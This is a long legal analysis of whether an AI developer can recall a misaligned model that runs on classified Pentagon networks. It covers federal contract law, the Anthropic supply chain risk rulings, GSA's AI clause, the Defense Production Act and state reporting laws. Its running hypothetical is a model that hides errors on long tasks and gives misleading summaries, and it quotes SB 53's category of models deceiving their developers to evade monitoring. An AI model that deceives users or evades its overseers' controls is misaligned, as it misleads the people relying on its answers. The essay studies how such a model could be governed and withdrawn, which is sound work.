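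Secrecy could stop the case. In a 2011 ruling on the A-12, a Navy stealth aircraft that the Pentagon canceled in 1991, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from judging a contractor's defense, the court should leave both sides where they were when the suit began. If a court took the same approach to a secret deployment, the model would keep running.

### Copyright, patents and ownership of the weights

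If an agency keeps running the model after the license expires, the developer can only seek payment for copyright infringement. If a business did the same, the developer could also ask a judge to order it to stop. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, however, owners of patents and copyrights must bring such claims against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award "reasonable and entire compensation" but can't stop the use.

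The statute also covers contractors that act for the government with its authorization or consent. Congress extended the patent rule to them during World War I so that patent suits would not hold up war production. If a cloud operator kept Claude running on the Department's instructions, it could therefore invoke the statute, and Anthropic would have to bring its claim against the government in the same court.

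The Navy's dispute with Bitmanagement, a German maker of 3D graphics software, shows how little a developer may recover by suing the government for infringement. The Navy had paid for a small number of licenses, and in 2013 it began installing the program on hundreds of thousands of computers. Bitmanagement had allowed the copying on condition that the Navy track the program's users, which the Navy failed to do. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that the copying was therefore infringement. Bitmanagement had sought almost $600 million, but the Court of Federal Claims awarded it $154,400 because the court priced the license by the number of people who had used the program rather than the number of computers it was installed on.

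A developer could copy Bitmanagement's approach by making safety a condition of the license. The license might cover long tasks only if a person checked the results. An agency that skipped the checks would then be infringing copyright as well as breaching the contract. But the developer would still get only money, and a payment the size of Bitmanagement's would not persuade a military command to give up a tool it relied on.

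It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, because American copyright law requires a human author and a training process sets the weights. Trade secret law fits better, since developers keep their weights confidential. But an agency that received its copy lawfully does not steal a secret by running it. If officials published the weights and destroyed their value, the developer could argue that the government had taken its property, but the usual remedy for that is compensation.

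Whether the developer can demand its file back depends first on who owns it. GSA's March draft would have left the base model with the developer but given the government all "Custom Developments", including models further trained for its use. A secret cloud region might then hold two versions of the same model with different owners. If both contained hidden errors, the developer would have no property claim on which to demand removal of the adapted version.

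Even a developer that clearly owns a model might not be able to compel its removal. In *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), a company that said it had bought coal from a federal agency asked for an order to stop the agency from delivering the coal to someone else. The Supreme Court held that this was a suit against the government itself, which had not consented to it. Congress has since allowed more suits of this kind, but claims that depend on a contract still face much the same barrier.

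The Defense Department has also been seeking broader rights. Trope describes a guide the Department published in August 2025 on intellectual property in AI programs. The Department wants licenses that let it maintain and upgrade AI systems for as long as it uses them, with or without the original developer. Such a license would help the Department repair a faulty model, but would also make it harder for the developer to argue that the Department's right to a copy had ended.

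Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government that holds the weights has the capability "on its own terms", because no vendor can withdraw it. The paper is a polemic, and much of its case about the AI industry is disputable, but it seems right on this point, at least for a weights file that keeps working without the developer's help.

### Why a court would not order the agency to keep its promise

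Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. For contracts, that consent comes mainly from the Tucker Act, which sends most sizable claims to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can review how agencies choose their contractors and can issue some minor orders along with a money judgment, but otherwise it can't order an agency to carry out a contract. A developer would need such an order, called specific performance, if an agency had promised to remove a model and then refused.

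The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people harmed by an agency's action ask an ordinary federal court for relief other than money, but not for relief that another statute "expressly or impliedly forbids". Courts have long read the Tucker Act as forbidding specific performance of government contracts. Otherwise, a contractor could avoid the limits on contract claims by describing its claim as a complaint about agency procedure.

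Courts often tell the two kinds of claim apart with a test from *Megapulse v. Lewis*, a 1982 D.C. Circuit case. They ask where the company's right comes from and what relief it wants. Megapulse made radio navigation equipment and sued to stop the Coast Guard from releasing its technical data. The court let the case go ahead because the company was relying on more than its contract.

Anthropic could use this precedent if the Department were about to give Claude's weights to a competitor, because a federal statute restricts officials' disclosure of trade secrets. The precedent would be much less useful for compelling removal. If Anthropic asked the Department to stop using a copy delivered under a contract, its right to object would come from the contract, so the Tucker Act would be an obstacle. If the license had expired, the right might come from copyright, and then 28 U.S.C. 1498 would limit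 Anthropic to compensation.

A developer could instead argue that some other law requires the agency to remove the model. The Supreme Court allowed such claims in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), but only where an agency has failed to take a specific action that the law requires. The developer would need a rule that left officials no choice, whereas the public rules on authorizations to operate leave it to the authorizing official to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

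Anthropic's own lawsuit shows what a court can do under the APA. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the company summary judgment on most of its claims, including claims under the APA. The court set aside measures the government had taken against Anthropic, but it did not tell the Department which model to run.

A developer that overcame these obstacles would still have to persuade a judge to interfere with the military. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because it could harm whales. The Supreme Court removed the disputed limits, largely because it gave great weight to what officers said about the training. An order to switch off a model during an operation would be harder to get than limits on training. The APA also excludes "military authority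 exercised in the field in time of war", which might cover a server in a command post near the fighting.

### What the released Pentagon contracts contain

Negotiated terms, where they exist, override most of the law above, so the actual agreements matter a good deal. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages from the Defense Department's 2025 prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and from later amendments. The outlet obtained the pages through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

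The article reports no termination terms. The agreements probably have some, since a two-year deal of this size would be odd without them, but the government blacked out much of the text before releasing it.

The released pages show that all four agreements call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" to address real problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, so both sides expected new versions. The companies also agreed to brief the Department on how their models perform and to forecast the risks of later ones. A developer could use those briefings to report a fault. But the article describes no rule on who decides to replace a model or what happens to the old copy.

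OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026, which covers its work on classified networks, has a section called "System Oversight" that the government redacted in full. The section might cover monitoring the model, shutting it down, or only supervising the OpenAI engineers whom the amendment places with military units. None of the released xAI or Google documents has such a section. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified deployment, so its absence there is weak evidence that OpenAI got something its competitors did not.

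A released document labeled P00003 has caused a dispute about what OpenAI signed. It calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines a military request. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6 agreeing to an expanded P00003. OpenAI says the released text was an earlier draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the final agreement omits it.

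A Justice Department lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the outlet contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Defense Department needed more time to investigate. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and nothing in the release is labeled a draft. Biddle also quotes a Pentagon official who suggested there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

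OpenAI knows what it signed and has denied the wording without qualification, so its account may well be right, but outsiders can't check it without the final text. The Department seems at least to have asked for the term.

A developer's promise that its model will rarely refuse requests would not affect who can remove the model, but it would weaken the only influence the developer keeps after delivery, the limits it trained into the weights. For example, a developer that found a fault in how the model handles long tasks might break its contract by training the next version to refuse them.

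### The "any lawful use" instruction

Hegseth's order to put an "any lawful use" term in the Department's AI contracts was part of an AI strategy he issued on January 9, 2026. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) places the strategy among several announcements meant to bring AI into use quickly.

The Department had already made this demand of Anthropic in the fall of 2025, during talks about using Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi, says that Anthropic's original agreement had no such term and that explicit wording of this kind is unusual in defense contracts.

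The term takes away one argument for withdrawal because it lets the developer object to a use only if that use is illegal. A use that the developer merely considers unsafe, such as letting the model work for hours without supervision, would normally be lawful. Without the term, a developer that had licensed a model only for intelligence analysis could object if a command used it to choose targets.

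But permission to use a model for any lawful purpose does not settle how long the permission lasts. A contract could allow any lawful use of Claude and still let Anthropic withdraw a version that hides errors, just as a car rental agreement can let the customer drive on any public road and still let the company recall the car for faulty brakes. The Department might still resist, because its officials called Anthropic's two limits a veto and could describe a right of withdrawal the same way.

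The instruction appears to remain in force. Anthropic's California lawsuit challenged the government for punishing the company when it refused the term, and the company's victory did not stop the Department from insisting on the term with other suppliers. It is less clear which contracts now contain the term. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) complained in July that the Department had announced its eight classified agreements with "virtually no details" about the terms.

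The dispute did not test whether a developer could force a removal. Amodei repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the Department's systems if the Department wanted a different vendor. The Department wanted to keep the model for several more months.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA, which buys for many other agencies, has written a standard clause for AI contracts. The March draft would have given the government an "irrevocable" license to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. It also would have barred the system from refusing work because of the company's "discretionary policies", though it did not require the company to retrain the model. After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

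The final clause took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
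| Government's license | Irrevocable during the contract, for any lawful government purpose | Limited to the purposes of the contract or order | No reported change from June |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the company fixes performance problems | The same | At any time |
| Company's liability for the cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, and owed only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

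Even the March license was irrevocable only for the length of the contract. During that time, a fault would not have entitled the developer to revoke it. The June license was narrower in purpose, but that doesn't necessarily mean the developer could revoke it. Will's list of GSA's later changes doesn't include a return to the broad license, so the narrower version probably survived.

The final clause lets an agency run its own automated tests for safety and truthfulness, and suspend use at any time without first identifying a performance problem. It gives the developer no such right to suspend. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, so a developer could not rely on a right to suspend in its ordinary terms of service if that right conflicted with the clause.

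The clause does require a company to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. This wording fits a hosted service that the company keeps adjusting. It fits the earlier example badly, because the model on the secret network has not changed.

Replacing a model also involves a delay. Under the March draft, companies had to make a reasonable effort to offer the new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major replacement, or 15 days before a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, praises the final clause for combining notice of changes with access to the successor and tests by the buyer. This is sensible protection against a sudden change in an ordinary product, but if the old version is dangerous, an agency may want to switch it off before testing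 its successor.

GSA's clause probably has little direct effect on the military's classified deployments. It governs contracts made under GSA's rules, while the Defense Department's known AI agreements are its own prototype deals. The clause also may not cover a developer in Anthropic's position. According to Wiley's alert, it defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data, and a developer that only delivers weights to an integrator doesn't handle any.

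### Could both sides agree to a right of withdrawal?

A clause that let a developer withdraw an unsafe version would probably be lawful if an authorized contracting officer signed it. No general procurement statute appears to forbid such a clause. Before the FAR rewrite, section 12.302 let contracting officers adapt most of clause 52.212-4 to commercial practice, including the paragraph on termination but not the one on disputes. GSA's commercial clause bans unilateral suspension unless the contract allows it. Even the March draft of the AI clause let the parties to an order revise its license terms by agreement. An other transaction agreement gives the parties more freedom to negotiate terms.

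The President's June 2026 memorandum is a more serious obstacle because it bars companies from disabling an AI system without the government's approval. A signed clause arguably gives that approval in advance, but an agency could read the memorandum as requiring approval each time. The parties could avoid the problem by requiring the agency to shut down a version within a set time after the developer gives notice that the version is unsafe.

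If a contracting officer accepted a withdrawal clause against the Secretary's instructions, the Department might also argue later that the clause did not bind it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held that people who deal with the government take the risk that an official has exceeded his authority. A developer would be wise to get approval from someone more senior before relying on such a clause.

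Even a valid removal clause would not lead to a court order to remove the model. If the agency ignored the developer's notice, the developer could claim damages, but it might struggle to prove any loss because an agency that kept using the model would probably also have kept paying for it. The people at risk from a misaligned model would be the analysts and soldiers who trusted its answers, and they are not parties to the contract.

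The clause would be most useful before anyone went to court. If it required the cloud operator to stop running a version once the developer gave notice, and the operator's own contract had the same term, the operator's staff could comply without fear of breaching that contract. The agency could not delete the clause on its own, because changes to a commercial contract under clause 52.212-4 need both sides' written agreement. But if a senior official told the staff to leave the model running, they would almost certainly obey, and the developer could then only seek money.

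## Can a developer that insists on limits be excluded as a supply chain risk?

As of December 2026, at least the Defense Department can exclude a developer that insists on limits as a supply chain risk. After Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude, the Department excluded the company under two statutes. A federal court in California struck down the exclusion under one statute in August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it under the other in September, by two votes to one. Neither court considered a developer that wants to withdraw a misaligned model, but the D.C. Circuit's reading of the statute might cover that developer too.

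### How a contract dispute became a security designation

When the Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, partly for technical reasons. To that extent, the limits resembled a manufacturer's warning about its product. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company believed that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that, when used for surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the Department that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail.

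Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. Hegseth announced the designation the next day and signed the formal determination on March 3.

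Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract, made the legal argument for excluding Anthropic as a supply chain risk. He wrote that what he saw as an "operational veto" in the company's terms met the legal definition. The "veto" was only a contractual right, and whether such a right can be a supply chain risk depends on which statute the Department uses.

### How the two definitions differ

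The older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from the defense authorization act for 2011. Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service had used malware on a USB drive to get into the Department's classified networks, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Their definitions are similar but differ in several important words.

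| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Stages of the product's life | Design through maintenance | The same stages, plus disposition and retirement |
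| The result | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the definition protects | National security systems | Information technology products and the information on them |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Required in advance, except when national security is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

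The difference in the first row matters most. To use section 3252 against an American company, the Department has to explain why that company might act as an adversary or help one. It can skip that step under section 4713, which covers risks from any person, including any supplier. The final verbs in section 3252, "subvert" and "degrade", imply harm, while section 4713 uses "manipulate", which can be harmless, as when a surgeon manipulates an instrument.

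Both statutes also require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Under section 3252, the Secretary must tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

### The California judgment of August 27

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on section 3252. She read the statute as concerning covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly in a contract negotiation. The Department had once read the law in much the same way, and its 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

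The government answered that a company so hostile in public might resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. The California court found nothing in the record to support that inference. By then the government had dropped its claim that Claude was technically riskier than other models and was relying on a lack of "trust". Lin thought that if distrust were enough, the Secretary could exclude any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the statute's limits would have no effect. She seems right about this statute, since it is hard to see what the word "adversary" adds if it includes a stubborn contractor.

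The Department also failed to show that it had considered milder measures. It could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he discussed none in his determination or in his six identical letters to congressional committees. In court, the government said that ordinary procurement powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Michael had not raised that concern in his memorandum, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict subcontracts with suspended or debarred companies.

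The wrong official also wrote the risk assessment. The Department's regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence, who has no stake in the contract, but Michael wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government argued that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in private. But the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department granted the company a Top Secret clearance and raised no supply chain concern. In another filing, the government said it feared Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so,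 accepting the Department's terms would not have removed the risk.

Michael kept negotiating after the designation. Lin inferred from this that the Department could tolerate the disagreement and was punishing the developer for the publicity. Officials may instead have been using the designation to get a better deal, but section 3252 doesn't allow that any more than it allows retaliation.

The judgment protected Anthropic from a punishment but did not give it a right to have its limits accepted. Still, Hegseth could not impose the ban he had announced on February 27, which would have forbidden every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized it.

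### The D.C. Circuit's decision of September 25

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges seemed to sympathize with the government at the argument in May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Both remarks would apply equally to OpenAI's or xAI's models.

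The D.C. Circuit held that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk under section 4713. Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. The majority pointed to the restrictions built into Claude and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. It reasoned that the dispute left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The California court had viewed the episode as only a question from one executive.

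CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the main passages of the majority's statutory reasoning. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case and dislikes the result. The majority read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under this reading, neither verb requires a bad motive or secrecy, and the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." The majority also gave the Department more deference because the case involved a judgment about national security.

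On this reading, Michael's "operational veto" argument is much stronger than it was in California. A company that trains a model to decline certain tasks controls the model's design, and the model refuses what the user wants. It doesn't matter that the company announced the restriction in advance or had good reasons for it.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She used the same tools of interpretation, along with the law's history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She objected that under the majority's rule, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

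The passages CCIA quotes from Henderson's opinion show her arguing that Anthropic did not fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports the opposite on its page about the D.C. Circuit case. It probably left out a "not" by mistake, since a judge who thought the definition covered Anthropic would have had little reason to dissent on that ground.

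Henderson's reading of section 4713 seems the better one. Judges usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of what comes before it, and "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious functions. In computer security, to "deny" a service usually means to attack it so that others can't use it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. Still, the text is loose enough that the majority's reading isn't absurd. It refers to "any person", attaches "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and includes "extract data", which needn't be malicious.

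The two rulings conflict over the Constitution but not over the statutes, because each court interpreted a different statute. The D.C. Circuit found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI. The California court found that the company's public criticism was a main reason. The evidence for the California court's finding is stronger, given what Michael wrote about the press.

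The courts also disagreed about urgency. Section 4713 lets the Secretary act first and give notice afterward if national security urgently requires it, and the D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. The California court saw no emergency, partly because the Department itself decides when to install a new version of Claude. Hegseth also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. Just Security took this as a sign that even he did not believe in the risk, and it also makes it hard to explain why he could not have given the company a week to respond.

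### Where the litigation stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

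The petition was still undecided on November 20. Morse predicts that the full court will grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but a split panel and a conflicting judgment in California also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

The D.C. Circuit has probably not yet issued its mandate, the order that formally puts its decision into effect. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported a delay on the day of the ruling, and under the federal appellate rules a timely petition for rehearing normally delays the mandate. The delay does little for Anthropic because the exclusion has been in effect since March and the court refused to suspend it.

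In California, the government appealed the March 26 temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The August judgment has since replaced the temporary order, so the government would normally have to appeal the judgment to undo it. It is unclear whether the government has done so.

For now, the Department may use section 4713 to keep Anthropic out of its contracts and out of other companies' work on those contracts. It may not use the section 3252 designation, and it can't stop a defense contractor from using Claude for unrelated business.

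### Would a safety recall clause count as a supply chain risk?

Suppose the developer in the earlier example negotiates a new contract that allows every lawful use of its model but lets the developer withdraw any version it finds to be hiding errors. The contract states this right explicitly and requires the developer to send its evidence with any notice of withdrawal. No court has decided whether the Department could exclude a developer for insisting on such a clause.

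Under the California court's reading of section 3252, the developer almost certainly could not be excluded, because a disclosed clause is an overt contract term and a developer that reports its own product's fault is not behaving like an adversary. Henderson's reading of section 4713 leads to the same result, because the clause is not deceptive. Under her reading, the developer would risk exclusion only if it abused the clause, for example by inventing a fault to stop an operation it disliked.

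The D.C. Circuit majority's reading gives the government a real argument. If "deny" means "decline to allow", a developer that withdraws a version of its model denies the use of that version. The definition also covers anyone who manipulates a product's "retirement", a word that does not appear in section 3252, and a developer that recalls a version determines when it is retired. Having a good reason would not help the developer, because the majority looks at what a supplier does rather than why. A commander who knew that the model might be withdrawn during an operation would face the same uncertainty that persuaded the majority in Anthropic's case.

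The developer's best reply is that it can't carry out a recall by itself. The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which work on a secret network without anyone's help. A recall clause, by contrast, has no effect unless the agency's own staff or contractors act on it, and if they ignore it, a court is very unlikely to order removal. Henderson understood the majority's rule to cover contractors that are "willing and able" to enforce their limits, and a developer with no access to the network isn't able to.

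The developer could also point out that the Department agreed to the recall clause. It would be odd for the Department to promise to shut down a faulty version, do so, and then blame the developer for denying it the model. But agreement offers limited protection, because the Department had worked under Anthropic's two limits for two years before Hegseth objected to them, and a later Secretary could also object to a recall clause.

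Another objection is that the government's argument would apply to too many companies. If declining to allow use is enough, every software license with an end date creates a supply chain risk, as does every company that might leave the defense business. The majority would presumably answer that the Secretary decides which of these risks are serious. The statute requires him to find that milder measures won't work, and several are available here, such as a longer notice period or a second model kept ready. But the same requirement did not protect Anthropic, even though the Department could have let the company's contracts end.

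The outcome would therefore depend heavily on how the clause works. The table gives the most likely result for each of three versions, assuming the developer discloses the clause and uses it honestly.

| Term in the contract | Section 3252, as the California court read it | Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit majority read it | Section 4713, as Henderson read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer may warn the agency and ask for a shutdown | Not a risk | Probably not a risk | Not a risk |
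| The agency must shut the version down after the developer's notice | Not a risk | Arguable, with deference favoring the government | Not a risk |
| The developer can switch the version off itself | Probably not a risk | Probably a risk | Probably not a risk |

The majority's reading could also make the Department more likely to keep running a flawed model. If a developer accidentally trains a model to hide errors, section 4713 may not cover the fault, because the developer has not "skillfully" arranged anything. The clause meant to deal with the fault fits the definition of a supply chain risk more easily, so a developer that fears exclusion might leave it out.

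The Department can refuse a recall clause without labeling the developer a supply chain risk, by choosing a supplier that doesn't ask for one. Exclusion is a much heavier penalty because it also stops integrators from using the developer's model in their work for the Department. The possibility of exclusion may be enough to discourage a small company from bringing up a recall clause.

### Could the Defense Production Act force a developer to keep supplying a model?

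In February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have kept Anthropic in the military's systems, whereas the designation would have pushed it out. The California court treated this threat as evidence that officials did not fear sabotage, since the Act would have made the company essential to national security. A military may depend on a supplier it distrusts, so officials could have held both positions, but it would then make more sense to find a replacement than to demand fuller use of the suspect product. Hegseth chose the designation, and nothing public suggests that he invoked the Act.

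The main power in the 1950 Act lets the President require a company to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before its other work. In 2020, President Trump used it to get ventilators from General Motors. A second, rarely used power lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary. Willfully disobeying an order is a crime. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so any new order would depend on whether they were in force at the time.

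Hegseth wanted Anthropic's services without the two restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may refuse a customer that won't meet its "regularly established" terms of sale, or an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have answered that Anthropic had already relaxed the policy for defense customers, so its terms were negotiable. Because the two limits existed only in the contract, the Defense Department would have been ordering the same Claude that Anthropic already supplied to it.

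An order to retrain Claude so that it refused fewer requests would have been harder to defend. The Act is mainly a way for the government to get a company's existing products and services before other customers do, and Anthropic could say that it had never offered a model like that. It could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about what Claude will and won't write, a question courts have not settled.

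If a developer calls its own model unsafe, the Act's effect depends on who runs the model. An agency that already has the weights on its own network can keep running them without an order. If the developer operates the service, or its engineers have to keep the system working, the government could use the Act to order the company to continue. The Act does not cover employment contracts, so individual engineers could still resign.

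Safety is not among the usual grounds for refusing a priority order. If the Department ordered a model that reports its own errors honestly, the developer could truthfully say it had no such model to deliver. If the Department ordered the existing model with its flaws, the developer could not use that excuse. It would have to argue that the order was not necessary for national defense, and a judge would probably defer to the President on that.

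The Act gives a developer that obeys an order a defense against lawsuits over the resulting damages, but it does not promise to reimburse what the developer pays to settle them. Chemical companies made Agent Orange, a herbicide the military used in Vietnam, under contracts the government placed using the Act. They later paid to settle claims by veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, and in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse two of the companies. A developer compelled to supply a model it considered misaligned would be wise to put its warning in writing and ask the government to agree in advance to cover any resulting claims.

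## If a developer finds its model misaligned, whom must it tell and who must act?

A developer that discovers in its own laboratory that its model is misaligned probably has no general legal duty to tell the federal government, although its contract may create one. If it does warn the government, officials must manage the risk, but no public rule requires them to switch the model off. People outside government can enforce almost none of these duties. Employees who think officials have ignored a warning can lawfully take it to an inspector general or to Congress.

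### What the state laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law doesn't cover models trained with 10^26 or fewer computing operations, however capable they are.

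Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals the weights. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this only if it happened outside a test designed to bring out such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

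The developer would probably not have to report the model that hides its errors on long tasks. Its researchers found the fault by testing, a misleading summary is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the model may have been deceiving its users rather than its developer. A developer that searches hard for deception and finds it in a purpose-built test has less to report than one that comes across it in everyday work. Legislators presumably did not want to punish companies for testing or overwhelm the state with test results.

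SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A report about the laboratory copy would rarely create such a conflict, but a report about events on a classified network easily could. The state office may share what it learns with the federal government but does not have to.

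New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in early 2026 to follow California's approach closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, so it will speed up some reports without adding many new ones. President Trump supported a proposal that could have overridden both laws, but negotiators left it out of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, MeriTalk reported. Neither state can order a federal agency to stop using a model, because states cannot regulate the federal government's own operations.

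### What defense contracts require

The Defense Department's standard cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident. Like the cloud clause, it covers only actions taken through computer networks, so a flaw found in the developer's laboratory does not count as an incident. The clause might apply later, if the Department found that the deployed copy had corrupted Department files.

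A less familiar clause, DFARS 252.246-7003, fits better. It requires contractors to report certain defects that could cause death, serious injury, the loss of a weapon system or major property damage, within 72 hours of getting credible information about them. The Department wrote it with hardware such as aircraft parts in mind. A developer could plausibly owe this notice if its model helped choose targets, but probably not if the model summarized supply records. The clause also applies only if it is in the contract, and the Department does not have to include it in its prototype agreements with developers. A developer might most naturally give a warning at the performance briefings in those agreements, but no deadline for reporting a fault is public.

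Even if its contract has no reporting clause, a developer that knows its model falls short of the contract and keeps billing without telling the government may violate the False Claims Act. An employee or other private person can sue under that law on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. These suits are the closest thing to outside enforcement of a duty to report. But the person suing would have to prove that the developer knew about the shortfall and that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. The case would be much weaker if the agency kept paying after it heard about the fault.

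The developer also has a selfish reason to tell the government. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some lawsuits over defective designs, on conditions that include warning the government about dangers the contractor knew of and the government did not. If a bad summary from the model led to a soldier's injury and the soldier sued, a developer that had not disclosed the misalignment could lose this defense. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as a product in such cases.

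### The voluntary framework and a pending bill

According to Lawfare, the June 2026 executive order on frontier models called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The framework would not apply if researchers found a fault six months after delivery, though the replacement model might go through it. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. These could include a private channel for reporting faults, but nothing public confirms one.

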